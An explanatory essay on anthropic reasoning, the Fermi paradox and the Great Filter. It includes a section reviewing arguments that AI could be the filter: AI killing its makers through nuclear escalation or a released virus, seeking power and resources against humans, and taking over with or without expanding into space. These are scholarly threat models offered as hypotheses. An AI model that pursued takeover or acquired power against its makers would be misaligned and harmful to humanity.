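Cook built a larger model for the Center on Long-Term Risk and applied each rule to it. Four of its eight parameters describe how life develops: the number of hard steps, their average hardness, the total delay, and the chance of passing any try-once steps. Two describe habitability: the longest time any planet stays habitable and how hospitable the early universe was. The last two are the fraction of civilisations that expand and how fast they expand.

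He gave each hard step a log-uniform prior from 1 billion to 10²⁰ billion years. He used three priors for the number of steps (bullish, balanced and bearish), with medians of 0, 1 and 3. With the balanced prior, there is about an even chance that civilisations arise less than once per observable universe. The evidence was that humanity appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for 4.5 billion years and will remain so for another 1 billion, and that we see no expanding civilisation.

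The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe. For anthropic decision theory, the figures show how strongly people should act as if we are alone.

| Rule | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Anthropic decision theory, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Anthropic decision theory, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |
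| SSA, counting all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, counting only civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

Including the inhabitants of expanding civilisations in the reference class changes the SSA results by only a few percentage points. The choice of reference class matters far less than the choice between SSA and SIA, at least in this model.

The empty sky explains part of the high figures under SSA. In 26% of the balanced prior, light from expanding civilisations would have reached every part of the universe by now, so nobody in our position would see an empty sky. Removing those cases raises the probability that we are alone. The rest of the increase comes from how typical humanity would be in each remaining case.

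Of a million random scenarios, the same one fitted the evidence best under both SIA and the narrower version of SSA. It had five hard steps averaging 75 billion years each, a delay of 1.5 billion years, and no habitable planets around red dwarfs. In this scenario, about 7,000 expanding civilisations would appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, and they would already control 22% of space. An expanding civilisation from Earth would eventually hold about 0.1% of the region it could have reached if it were alone.

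SSA still favours our being alone, even though this crowded scenario fits so well, because a prior can contain many empty universes that fit moderately well and only a few crowded ones that leave room for us. SIA gives each crowded universe extra weight for the number of civilisations like ours it contains, enough to outweigh the empty ones.

Total utilitarians using anthropic decision theory should act as if there are about 40 expanding civilisations in a region the size of the reachable universe. This is fewer than in the best-fitting scenario because their choices matter more when each civilisation has more space. Here Cook assumed that influence over the future is proportional to the space a civilisation controls. (How much of that space others would use in humanity's absence is a separate question.)

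Conflict or trade between civilisations could change these results. If civilisations were very likely to fight over the whole region, even total utilitarians should act as if there were none nearby, because they could achieve much less if there were many. If trade were profitable enough, average utilitarians should act as if there were many. These examples are deliberately simple, but they show that the ethical theory alone does not determine which possibility people should plan for.

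Cook also tested whether it matters if expanding civilisations run computer simulations containing people like us. These simulated people could greatly outnumber those on real planets. The results hardly changed, with the chance of being alone staying at 0.2% or less under SIA and at 64% or more under SSA.

### The dispute over long-lived planets

Cook's SSA results contradict Hanson and colleagues, who used the same kind of reasoning to conclude that expanding civilisations exist. They disagree because they explain humanity's early appearance differently. In Cook's model, our early appearance is mainly evidence against long-lived habitable planets. If planets around red dwarfs are unsuitable for advanced life, most civilisations appear on planets like Earth, and we are not especially early.

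Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues switched reference classes partway through. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing humanity with civilisations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, but then argued that humanity is early by comparing it with all civilisations, including any on planets that last for trillions of years.

Whether we compare humanity with all civilisations greatly affects the estimated number of hard steps. Cook gives the example of two equally numerous kinds of planet, habitable for 5 billion and 100 billion years. With five hard steps, only about one civilisation in 3 million would arise on the short-lived kind, compared with about one in 21 if there were only one step. Finding ourselves on a short-lived planet after 4.5 billion years is about 46,000 times as likely with one step as with five. So if we compare humanity with all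 civilisations, the evidence that makes us look early is also evidence against many hard steps.

Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (2022), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this restates his own point. Without a deadline, we must assume either few hard steps or no long-lived habitable planets, both of which he had always acknowledged as possible explanations. A deadline cuts off most of the time that life would have on long-lived planets, so our being on a short-lived one is weaker evidence against long-lived planets being habitable.

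Hanson also objected to Cook's priors, which favour few steps and short-lived planets. Cook's median for the longest habitable time was about 10 billion years, but Hanson put the median lifetime of actual planets at 5,000 billion years. He argued that an analysis that gives so little weight to many steps and long-lived planets cannot show that the two are incompatible.

In *All of Tristan Cook's Comments + Replies*, Cook agreed that there are other reasons to expect more than three hard steps, such as the apparent difficulty of particular transitions, and called his own prior naive for leaving them out. But he maintained that it is a mistake to estimate the number of steps from Earth's remaining time and then also judge humanity against all civilisations.

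Cook had also tried a prior that strongly favoured long-lived planets, with only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. After he applied SSA, that chance rose to 55%, and the probability that we are alone was about 58%. So the evidence can overcome even a strong prior belief in long-lived planets. Hanson responded that most of the remaining probability belonged to universes with too few expanding civilisations to set a deadline, where one would expect this result.

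A deadline would also leave part of the puzzle unexplained. Suppose planets became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and expanding civilisations filled space by 20 billion years. A long-lived planet could then have up to 15 billion years for its hard steps, about three times as long as Earth has. With six hard steps, it would be over 700 times as likely as Earth to produce a civilisation. Humanity's position would be far less unusual than with no deadline, but it would still be unusual.

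For the deadline to come at the right time, expanding civilisations must also be common enough to fill space fairly soon, but not so common that they reached Earth before humans appeared. Cook found that for most combinations of the number of steps and their hardness, space ends up either almost full or almost empty. Because the hardness is so uncertain, it would take some luck for the universe to be filling up just now.

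Ruling out red dwarfs also requires the strong assumption that their planets are almost completely unsuitable, or lose their habitability long before their stars burn out. Red dwarfs live so long that, even with only two hard steps, making their planets a hundred times less suitable would offset little of their advantage.

### What red dwarfs could settle

*Solar Hegemony* (2025) considers both ways red dwarfs could fail to produce many observers. Intelligence might rarely develop on their planets, or the planets might stay suitable for only a small part of the star's life, for instance because their geological activity stops. The paper concludes that these stars are unlikely to host observers like us, but it infers this from the fact that we do not orbit one. It therefore does not independently support Cook's answer, which depends on the same fact.

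On its own, the fact that we live near a sun-like star is fairly weak evidence that most observers do. Under Brewer and colleagues' proposed rule, someone who initially thought every division of observers between sun-like stars and red dwarfs equally likely would raise their probability that most live near sun-like stars from 50% to 75%. The evidence becomes overwhelming only when hard-steps models predict that nearly all observers live near red dwarfs.

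Brewer and colleagues add that this kind of reasoning concerns individual observers. If civilisations near sun-like stars have larger populations, most observers would live near such stars even if most civilisations did not. Life around red dwarfs could also appear mainly in the far future, because we can infer little about its timing from when we appeared unless the two kinds of star have something in common.

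Direct evidence about red dwarf planets would therefore be very valuable to anyone who accepts SSA. According to Cook, if we were certain that these planets can support advanced life, we should think it likely that expanding civilisations exist within our future reach. His figures show that this still depends on the other priors. When he spread the priors widely and assumed that planets could last at least 30 billion years, SSA gave a 59% chance that we are alone. The chance was 40% when he used only the evidence that Earth is not inside an expanding civilisation, without assuming that we would have seen one from a distance.

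The same discovery would hardly matter to supporters of SIA, because they should already be nearly certain that other civilisations exist, whether or not they can live around red dwarfs.

### Why the rule matters more than the number of steps

Cook's bullish prior has a median of 0 hard steps, and the bearish prior has a median of 3. Under the narrower version of SSA, switching from the bullish prior to the bearish one multiplies the odds that we are alone by about 6. With the balanced prior, switching from that version of SSA to SIA divides the odds by more than 5,000. Within this model, changing the anthropic rule makes more difference than any plausible revision of Earth's history would.

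The number of steps matters so little under SIA because hardness can make up for it. A theory on which civilisations are a thousand times rarer loses about a thousandfold in probability compared with one on which they are common. Whether there are two steps or eight, most of the probability goes to cases where the steps are just easy enough to produce many civilisations without filling the space that humanity needed. (SIA also favours cases where few civilisations go on to expand, which bears on humanity's own chances of survival.)

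Strong enough evidence could still outweigh SIA, which shifts the odds between Common and Rare by a factor of only 10,000. If biologists had shown that Common was a million times less likely than Rare to begin with, Rare would still be 100 times more likely after the shift. But they have shown nothing like this about the hard steps. The plausible hardness of each step spans so many powers of ten that many crowded universes can't be ruled out, and SIA favours those.

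Under SSA, the biological and astronomical evidence matters much more. The number of steps affects how early humanity appears to be, and so how strongly its date counts as evidence against long-lived planets or for a deadline. How hard the steps are affects whether there are enough civilisations to set such a deadline. The work on Earth's history is therefore most useful to people who reject SIA.

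Cook gives a reason to be wary of the versions of SSA in the table. He judges a rule by whether it leads people to make the choices they would have wanted to commit to in advance. SIA can do this when combined with a suitable decision theory, and so can SSA if the reference class contains only observers with exactly your experiences. He argues that SSA with any wider reference class cannot, under any standard decision theory. Even if he is right, there is still a case for acting as if we are alone, because average utilitarians reach almost the same figures through anthropic decision theory.

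None of the arguments for or against these rules justifies near-certainty about which is right. Using Cook's balanced prior, someone who gave equal weight to SIA and the narrower version of SSA would put the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at about 43%. The chance would be 17% if they gave SIA 80% of the weight, and 68% if they gave it 20%.

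## Could AI be the Great Filter?

If civilisations like ours are common, something must stop nearly all of them from spreading through space after they reach our stage. Some researchers suspect that AI does this. If they are right, humanity's prospects are very poor. But AI that destroys its makers may spread through space in their place, in which case it would not explain why space looks empty.

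### The case for AI

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, concludes largely by elimination that AI could be the filter. Natural disasters are too rare, since a 2019 study put the chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000 per year. Climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to respond. Humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons, which are hard to build. Bailey thinks a better candidate would be a technology, such as AI, that spreads easily, that its makers do not fully understand, and that acts too fast for them to stop.

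Bailey compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and notes that the Neanderthals fared badly alongside modern humans. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, more power and a better chance of survival, so AIs with very different goals might all compete with their makers.

However, Bailey dismisses the hard steps too quickly. He argues that Earth is probably an average planet, so life and intelligence should arise easily on others like it. But because of Carter's selection effect, Earth could be typical of the planets that produce observers and still be very unusual among planets as a whole.

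The radio astronomer Michael Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI will nearly always come before self-sustaining settlements on several planets. A civilisation that already had such settlements could lose one to an AI disaster and learn from it. He reasons that AI can improve about as fast as computing allows, whereas settlers need large amounts of energy, better materials and ways to survive in a hostile environment.

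He suggests two ways the race could end. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons, and a conflict could then escalate to nuclear war faster than anyone intended. Or a superintelligent AI might come to see its makers as a nuisance and release a lethal virus.

Garrett concludes that a technical civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, the Drake equation gives the Milky Way about one new civilisation per century. Only one or two would then exist at any time, which is consistent with radio searches having found none.

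The failure to detect other civilisations is only weak evidence for such short lifetimes. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, the same equation would put about 100 of them among the galaxy's 100 billion or so stars, and today's searches would probably miss those too. Garrett bases his figure of 100 to 200 years on his view of how quickly AI develops.

### Why an expanding AI is not a filter

The main objection, made by Robin Hanson, Katja Grace and Anders Sandberg among others, is that an AI that killed its makers could expand into space in their place. The Great Filter has to explain why nothing expands into space, and an AI that spread between the stars would be as visible as its makers would have been, and as likely to have reached Earth by now.

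AI can therefore be part of the filter only through silent extinction or through a takeover by AI that doesn't expand into space. Garrett's nuclear war scenario qualifies if the war destroys the machines along with the people, but his virus scenario doesn't, because the AI survives. He accepts that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel, so his explanation works only if nearly all of them fail too.

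Bailey also suggests that an AI built elsewhere might be moving through space and destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. But that AI would be an expanding civilisation, so we would still need to explain why we see no sign of it. It would also have had little reason to wait for humans, since oxygen in Earth's air has been a possible sign of life for over 2 billion years.

The visibility objection is weaker only for very fast expansion that began recently or very far away, which we might not have seen yet.

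### Would AI stay at home?

One reply is that AI might not want to expand. Martin Rees and Mario Livio proposed this in Scientific American in 2024, arguing that natural selection favoured aggression in living things but would not shape machines. Walton, in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, finds it contrived to suppose that AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers but then never expand. Bailey's argument has the same difficulty, because a desire for resources would give AI a reason to leave its home planet as well as to compete with humans.

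Walton adds that natural selection would eventually shape any AI that spread across a galaxy. Its copies would be too far apart to keep each other identical, and the ones best at spreading would become the most common. This doesn't show that an AI would start spreading. An AI that wanted its goals never to change might even stay where it was because it didn't trust distant copies of itself.

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov gave a different reason in a Russian newspaper in May 2026. He argued that as civilisations become too complex for their members to manage, they will hand major decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would drop the idea, and civilisations would stay home without anyone having to die.

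Sergey Ivliev responds to Popov in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. He agrees that AI might reject grand projects, but thinks it would still want backups in case of a disaster at home. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the energy in the sunlight that crosses a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. Ivliev argues that a backup is worthwhile if

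*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a disaster that would otherwise end the civilisation, *V* is the value it places on surviving, and *c* is the cost. For a civilisation with automated industry in space, *c* would be tiny.

The formula leaves out the risk that the probes might malfunction or become rivals. Ivliev thinks strict limits on copying would deal with this, but a cautious AI might disagree. His better argument is that civilisations would have different goals. If there are many civilisations, a general tendency to stay home cannot keep the sky empty, because a single exception could spread across the galaxy.

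### Could AI and its makers die together?

Mutual destruction avoids this problem, because destroyed machines cannot expand, whatever their goals were. Walton considers it a more reasonable filter than an AI that survives but does not expand. One reader of his essay suggested that an AI might learn enough from its makers to destroy them, but still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and later destroy itself.

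For this to happen, AI must become capable of killing everyone before machines can run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from automated industry that could maintain and extend itself beyond Earth. Companies plan to put AI computers in orbit, and SpaceX has proposed up to a million such satellites, but these would still depend on factories on the ground. There could therefore be a dangerous period of a century or so, much as Garrett supposes, but it is hard to believe that almost every civilisation would be caught in it.

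In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) expects birth rates to fall in any prosperous civilisation that has contraception. If women on Earth eventually average 1.35 children each, his model projects that the population will fall to 10 million by 2549 and below 10,000 soon after 3000. He expects machines to take over more of the work but remain unconscious tools that stop when the last people die. He treats the fact that we see no sign of other civilisations as evidence that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonising the universe.

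This inference fails because expansion doesn't require consciousness. People could build unconscious machines that mine asteroids and copy themselves, and a population that took centuries to shrink would have plenty of time to launch them. Birth rates could also recover if even a small group kept having larger families. And if hard steps prevented other civilisations from arising, there would be no alien machines to see.

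The last reply is that machines might expand without our noticing. Ivliev expects small probes that use little energy and leave no trace a galaxy survey could detect. This would explain why the sky looks empty but would not make AI the filter, because these civilisations would have expanded.

Ivliev doubts that such probes are already here. At 1% of the speed of light they could cross the galaxy in 10 million years, about a thousandth of its age, so he concludes that probably no civilisation within reach of the solar system developed self-sustaining space industry long ago. But few people have looked for small artefacts on the Moon or the asteroids, so the evidence that the probes are absent is much weaker than the evidence against rebuilt galaxies.

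### How reliable would the filter have to be?

If AI is the Great Filter, Garrett's assumptions allow very few exceptions. One new civilisation per century adds up to 50 million over the past 5 billion years. If AI stopped 99% of them, 500,000 would still expand. If only one in a million escaped, about 50 would expand, and any that set out more than 10 million years ago could have reached Earth even at 1% of the speed of light. For the expected number of escapes to be no more than one, at most 1 in 50 million civilisations could escape.

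It is hard to think of an AI disaster that would stop almost every civilisation. Civilisations would differ in biology, politics and caution, and some would presumably build AI slowly or not at all. A filter this strong would also have to stop civilisations that saw the danger and tried hard to avoid it.

*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that civilisations may fail from no single cause, but from the many dangers they face over a long time. This makes near-certain failure easier to explain, but only if expansion takes very long. At a 10% risk of extinction per century, about 1 in 50 million civilisations would survive 17,000 years. If civilisations could expand after three centuries, the risk would have to be about 99.7% per century to leave the same fraction.

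Alternatively, far fewer civilisations may have arisen in the first place. Garrett put the combined chance that a suitable planet develops life, intelligence and technology at 10%, but acknowledged that biologists suggest far lower values. If the chance were one in a billion, the Milky Way would have produced an average of only half a civilisation in 5 billion years, and AI would not be needed to explain why we see no others.

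AI could still be extremely dangerous while accounting for only a small part of the filter. The filter has to reduce a star's odds of producing a civilisation that expands to Earth by about 21 powers of ten to explain why none of Hanson's billion trillion stars has done so. A risk that destroyed 99% of civilisations would account for only two of those powers.

### Dividing the filter between past and future

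The absence of visible alien civilisations limits the product of two probabilities: the chance that a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and the chance that such a civilisation then expands. If fewer civilisations arise, a larger share of them could expand without our seeing any.

*Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) makes a similar calculation for how long civilisations last. It assumes that the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, that each can support life for 5 billion years, and that each produces one technological civilisation. The galaxy would then average no more than one civilisation at a time only if civilisations lasted about 5,000 years or less. If only one planet in a thousand produced a civilisation, the limit would rise to 5 million years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that these are upper limits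 and not predictions.

The same trade-off applies to the hard steps. Suppose we would know if a civilisation had expanded from any of 10¹⁶ habitable planets, each with 4 billion years available for hard steps. The last column of the table shows the largest share of civilisations that could expand if we expect no more than one expansion.

| Difficulty of the past | Civilisations like ours | Largest share that could expand |
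|---|---|---|
| No hard steps, but only one planet in a million is suitable | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five hard steps averaging 75 billion years | 36 million | 1 in 36 million |
| Five hard steps averaging 750 billion years | 360 | 1 in 360 |
| Five hard steps averaging 7,500 billion years | 0.0036 | No limit |

If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the sky must look empty because suitable planets are rare or because an unlikely step still lies ahead of humanity. If past steps were instead as hard as in the last row, the sky would look empty even if every civilisation expanded.

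We don't know which row is closest to the truth, so we have to use the empty sky to update our beliefs about the past and the future together. Suppose the second and fourth rows are equally likely. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of an extreme late filter, which lets only one civilisation in a billion expand, and that without such a filter, one in ten expands.

The empty sky rules out having both many civilisations and no late filter. This raises the probability of a late filter from 1% to only about 2%, because hard steps in the past would also explain it. The probability would rise to 9% if we had been 90% sure beforehand that the past steps were the easier ones, and to 91% if we had been 99.9% sure.

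Evidence that the past steps were easy is therefore bad news, but only to the extent that it rules out other explanations for why we see no alien civilizations. Mills and colleagues' argument about environmental delays doesn't rule them out, because it doesn't show that every step was easy.

### The self-indication doomsday argument

The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to theories with more observers, which the example above does not. The second row of the table has 10 billion times as many civilisations as the fourth, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to the fourth by 10 billion. The probability that there is no late filter then falls to about one in 100 million.

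Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, pointed out that the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a late filter. She compared possible worlds in which the filter comes at different stages. Few planets reach our stage if the filter comes early, whereas many reach it and then fail if the filter comes late. The sky looks equally empty in both cases, but a late filter leaves many more people in our position, and SIA favours worlds with more such people.

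SIA usually blocks doomsday arguments. It cancels the original Doomsday argument, which relies on birth order, by favouring long futures because they contain more people. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why this defence fails for the Great Filter. Theories about the filter also differ in how many civilisations reach our stage, and that difference remains after the cancellation.

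*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's original argument leaves out time. If civilisations everywhere had only just begun to appear, many could exist today and none would yet have had time to expand. This is a good objection to the simplest version of the argument. But probes could cross a galaxy in 10 million years, and planets have been forming for billions of years, so the objection holds only if all these civilisations appeared at almost the same time.

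Rejecting SIA may not avoid the problem either. Grace's thesis, whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), applied three rules for reasoning from our own existence. Two reliably implied that people had underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, did too, but gave different results for some settings of the model.

### What happens to the chance of expanding

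Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, put Grace's idea into a model of expanding civilisations that includes their dates. SIA weights each possible universe by the number of civilisations like ours that appear today in space nobody has yet taken. This number is proportional to

γ × e^(−γ × q × v³ × s).

Here γ is the rate at which civilisations like ours appear, *q* is the fraction that expand, *v* is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and *s* is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. The first factor counts new civilisations, and the second is the fraction of space that remains free.

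More civilisations increase the weight until their expansion starts to fill the available space. If *q* is ten times smaller, γ can be ten times larger before this happens, so ten times as many civilisations like ours can exist. Olson and Ord thought almost any order of magnitude was plausible for γ and gave each one equal prior probability. Summing over all possible values of γ then divides the prior probability of each *q* by *q*.

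Suppose we think it equally likely that 1%, 10% or 100% of civilisations expand:

| Fraction that expand | Prior | Prior ÷ fraction | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/3 | 33.3 | 90% |
| 10% | 1/3 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 100% | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1% |

Our estimate of the chance that a civilisation like ours expands was 37% on average before we applied SIA. Afterwards it is 2.7%.

A sky survey that finds no expanding civilisations does not change this result, because a lower γ explains the empty sky whatever the value of *q*. Only humanity's own expansion would reverse it. A civilisation's chance of expanding is proportional to *q*, so humanity's expansion would multiply the probability of each value of *q* by *q* and restore the original estimates.

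Civilisations might survive but choose to stay home, which could also explain the missing expansion. Olson and Ord show that the estimated chance of survival still falls in this case. If *q* is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance of then choosing to expand, and the two are independent, SIA lowers both estimates in the same way. It also lowers the estimated chance of surviving each danger that all civilisations must pass.

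Expansion speed gives a partial test of the prediction about survival. The formula also divides the probability of each speed by the cube of that speed, because slow expansion leaves more free space. If top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light seemed equally likely beforehand, SIA would make the slower one 99.9% likely. A complete sky survey that found nothing would cancel this shift. Without such a survey, Olson and Ord expect projects to build fast interstellar craft to meet unexpected difficulties. If very fast craft prove practical, that would count against either SIA or the model, and so against the prediction.

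The result also depends on how rare we think civilisations might be. If biologists showed that civilisations like ours appear less than about once per billion galaxies every billion years, there would be too few to fill space even if all of them expanded. SIA would then barely favour a low *q*. Strong enough evidence that the steps were very hard would therefore defeat this argument, but the evidence from Earth's history is far too weak to do so.

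### How the argument undermines itself

The same rule may instead favour the conclusion that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, written from interviews with Carl Shulman, Mark Xu points out that people in our apparent position need not live on real planets. A civilisation that had spread between galaxies could run computer simulations of its past, full of people who think they live before any expansion.

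Suppose each galaxy under such a civilisation contained a trillion of these simulated people for every real person who would exist at our stage if every civilisation failed. SIA would then favour successful expansion by a trillion to one. Xu concludes that someone who accepts SIA should expect to be in a simulation and have no strong view on whether real civilisations face a late filter. Even a small initial chance that such simulations are possible would outweigh the doomsday argument.

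Supporters of the doomsday argument can reply that it still applies if we assume we are not simulated. On that assumption, SIA favours worlds where many civilisations reach our stage and few expand. People who care mainly about the long-term future may have reason to make that assumption, since their choices would matter far more in a real civilisation than in a simulation that might soon be switched off. And if we are in a simulation, our civilisation probably won't reach the stars either.

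This saves the conditional version of the argument, but the argument no longer straightforwardly predicts that humanity will fail. Its supporters must accept SIA when it favours one real world over another, but set aside its much stronger support for simulations. Xu and Shulman prefer something closer to anthropic decision theory. For a total utilitarian using that theory, the bad news largely stops affecting choices that bring benefits only if civilisations expand. The chance of those benefits is proportional to *q*, which cancels the division by *q*.

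### Silent extinction and takeover

The empty sky and the doomsday argument bear on whether civilisations expand, not on who controls them. They can therefore raise the probability that humanity goes extinct and nothing expands into space afterwards, while lowering the probability that an AI takes over and expands.

Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the second column, which are invented for illustration. If they then raise the total probability that nothing expands beyond Earth from 20% to 40%, without learning anything about the cause, the probability of each outcome without expansion doubles, and the probability of each outcome with expansion falls by a quarter.

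| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Silent extinction | 4% | 8% |
| AI takeover that stays home | 1% | 2% |
| Humans survive but stay home | 15% | 30% |
| AI takeover that expands | 20% | 15% |
| Humans expand | 60% | 45% |

The total probability of takeover falls from 21% to 17%, even though extinction has become more likely. If the person had thought that most AIs that took over would not expand into space, the total would have risen. The odds that humans rather than AI expand remain three to one, because the sky would look the same in either case.

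People who reject SIA should usually raise their estimate of the probability of silent extinction only slightly, because hard steps or rare planets can explain the empty sky, and any late filter could involve other weapons, falling populations or a choice to stay home. AI would account for only part of any increase. People who accept SIA and assume we are not in a simulation should raise their estimate much more, but they too have little reason to attribute all of the increase to AI.

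The empty sky is no reason to worry more about a takeover by an AI that then expands through space, but it is little reassurance either. Even if every civilisation that reached our stage had lost control to such an AI, the sky would still look empty if those civilisations were rare enough. Estimates of the probability of takeover therefore have to rest mainly on evidence about AI itself, including what goals AI systems acquire and whether people can control them.

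## How should the rarity of intelligence change the weight given to AI extinction risk?

The weight an AI catastrophe deserves depends on its probability and on how much would be lost. Whether other civilisations exist has little bearing on the probability, but it could greatly change how much would be lost.

The effect is simplest for silent extinction, after which nothing from Earth expands into space. If an AI survives and expands instead, the loss depends on the AI's goals.

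### What silent extinction would cost

Let 1 be the value humanity would create if it used the whole reachable universe. The long-run loss from silent extinction is then

*S* × (1 − *R* × *V*).

Here *S* is the share of the reachable universe that humanity would have used. *R*, the recovered share, is the fraction of those resources that others would eventually use if humanity did not. *V* is the value others would create per unit of resources, relative to what humanity would have created.

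If humanity has no competitors and would have used everything, the loss is 1. If it would have used only 5%, and others would recover 70% of that and use it equally well, the loss is 0.05 × (1 − 0.7), or 0.015. Other civilisations therefore reduce the loss both by leaving less for humanity to use and by taking over much of what it would have used.

Nobody has direct evidence about *V*. The table shows how much it matters when others recover 70%.

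| Value others create per unit (humanity = 1) | Loss, as a share of what humanity would have created |
|---|---|
| 1 (equally good) | 30% |
| 0.5 (half as good) | 65% |
| 0 (worthless) | 100% |
| −1 (as bad as humanity is good) | 170% |

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that *V* is probably below 1. What people would want after careful thought depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so humanity's descendants are more likely than aliens to want it too. The writer Brian Tomasik adds that humans may be more compassionate than a typical alien civilisation. But he also worries that minds modelled on ours could suffer in more of the ways we care about.

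In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), Maxime Riché starts by assuming that humanity is typical, which would put *V* near 1. Riché suggests the future is so uncertain that knowing a civilisation's ancestors were human may tell us little about how well it will use its resources. One objection is that people alive today can try to steer humanity's future but not anyone else's. If their efforts can make that future much better or worse, it would be a coincidence if it turned out exactly as good as the average.

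People who hope that every intelligent species would discover the same moral truths, but aren't certain of it, should expect aliens to do as well as humanity in some cases and worse in others, which puts *V* below 1 on average. This argument depends on humanity's descendants keeping values we approve of, which nobody can guarantee over billions of years.

The formula also applies if we expect every civilisation to do more harm than good. Humanity's survival might still be better than its extinction, because humanity would keep others out of some of the space. With a recovered share of 70%, survival is better if the others would be more than about 1.4 times as harmful as humanity.

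### Why being alone would raise the stakes

An article in Common Dreams (2021) considers the possibility that we are the only intelligent beings in our galaxy, and perhaps in the supercluster of galaxies around it. If so, people alive today might be deciding whether billions of stars are populated for billions of years. The writer Holden Karnofsky calls this "wild", and the article accepts that it could be true.

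The philosopher William MacAskill explained in 2023 how this depends on aliens. If they would settle the Milky Way anyway, preventing human extinction changes how its resources are used, but not whether they are used. Toby Ord replied that he thought humanity was probably alone in the region it could affect, though he found the alternative quite plausible. If Ord is right, *S* could be close to 1 and *R* close to 0, so silent extinction might leave some 20 billion galaxies unused.

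MacAskill also described a much more reassuring view that someone could reasonably hold. On this view, there is a 90% chance that Earth would produce another technological species after humanity, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the same star systems. If these chances are independent, there is only a 1% chance that nobody replaces humanity. If the replacements would do about as much good as humanity, the loss from extinction would be roughly a hundredth of what Ord's view implies for the same region.

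### Who would fill the gap

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that discovering alien life nearby should change how people compare disasters. The philosopher Derek Parfit had compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would destroy humanity's whole future. Tabarrok replied that if aliens would create an equally valuable future, most of the harm comes from the first 99% of deaths.

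That conclusion holds only if others would replace nearly everything humanity would have done. Even one solar system could support far more people than are alive today, so if others failed to replace a small share of humanity's future, that loss could still outweigh the deaths in the war. Tabarrok also thought that people with alien neighbours should be more willing to gamble on AI and biotechnology. But AI is a poor example, because if the gamble fails, the AI could take galaxies that those neighbours would have used.

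In *What Is At Stake?*, Robin Hanson uses the model of expanding civilisations to reach the more moderate conclusion that much of the universe's future value doesn't depend on us, but an "astronomical amount" does. His reasoning is that humanity's descendants would have a very long time to themselves before meeting aliens, and could influence the mixture of cultures afterwards. The loss formula leaves out this influence because it counts only the space each civilisation uses.

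Lukas Finnveden estimated both *S* and *R* in 2019. He started from a prior like the one in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", with vast uncertainty about how often life begins. He ruled out densities of civilisations at which another one would probably have reached our galaxy by now, then weighted each remaining density by the number of civilisations like ours it would produce. The self-indication assumption (SIA) requires this weighting, as does anthropic decision theory for total utilitarians. Most of the weight falls on a fairly narrow range just below the densities he ruled out.

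Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading at 80% of the speed of light, with each galaxy going to the first to arrive. At the middle estimate of their density, craft from Earth were first to reach only 0.5% of the space accessible to them, and other civilisations would eventually have reached nearly all of that space anyway. Humanity's average share across all the densities was larger, because it could claim far more space when civilisations were rarer.

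On average, other civilizations would already have taken 95% of the reachable universe by the time craft from Earth arrived. If humanity never expanded, they would eventually take about 70% of the remaining 5% according to Finnveden's summary, or 64% according to the detailed results. This share stayed between roughly 50% and 80% when Finnveden varied the speed of travel, the history of planet formation and other assumptions.

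Finnveden's simulation leaves out fighting. In about 1.7% of the reachable universe, humanity's expansion would bring two civilisations into contact where there would otherwise have been only one. Humanity's survival would be worth less than the formula implies if such meetings usually led to war, and more if they usually led to trade.

### Why the lonely case can dominate

Suppose humanity has a 30% chance of being alone in the reachable universe, and Finnveden's averages apply if it is not. Suppose also that other civilizations would use resources just as well as humanity would.

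| Case | Probability | Loss from silent extinction | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Not alone | 70% | 0.015 | 0.0105 |

About 97% of the expected loss comes from the lonely case, even though that case is less likely. It would still contribute about 90% if others would create nothing of value. These percentages are rough because Finnveden's averages already include some nearly empty universes. But the losses differ so much that the lonely case contributes more than half of the total whenever its probability is above about 1.5%.

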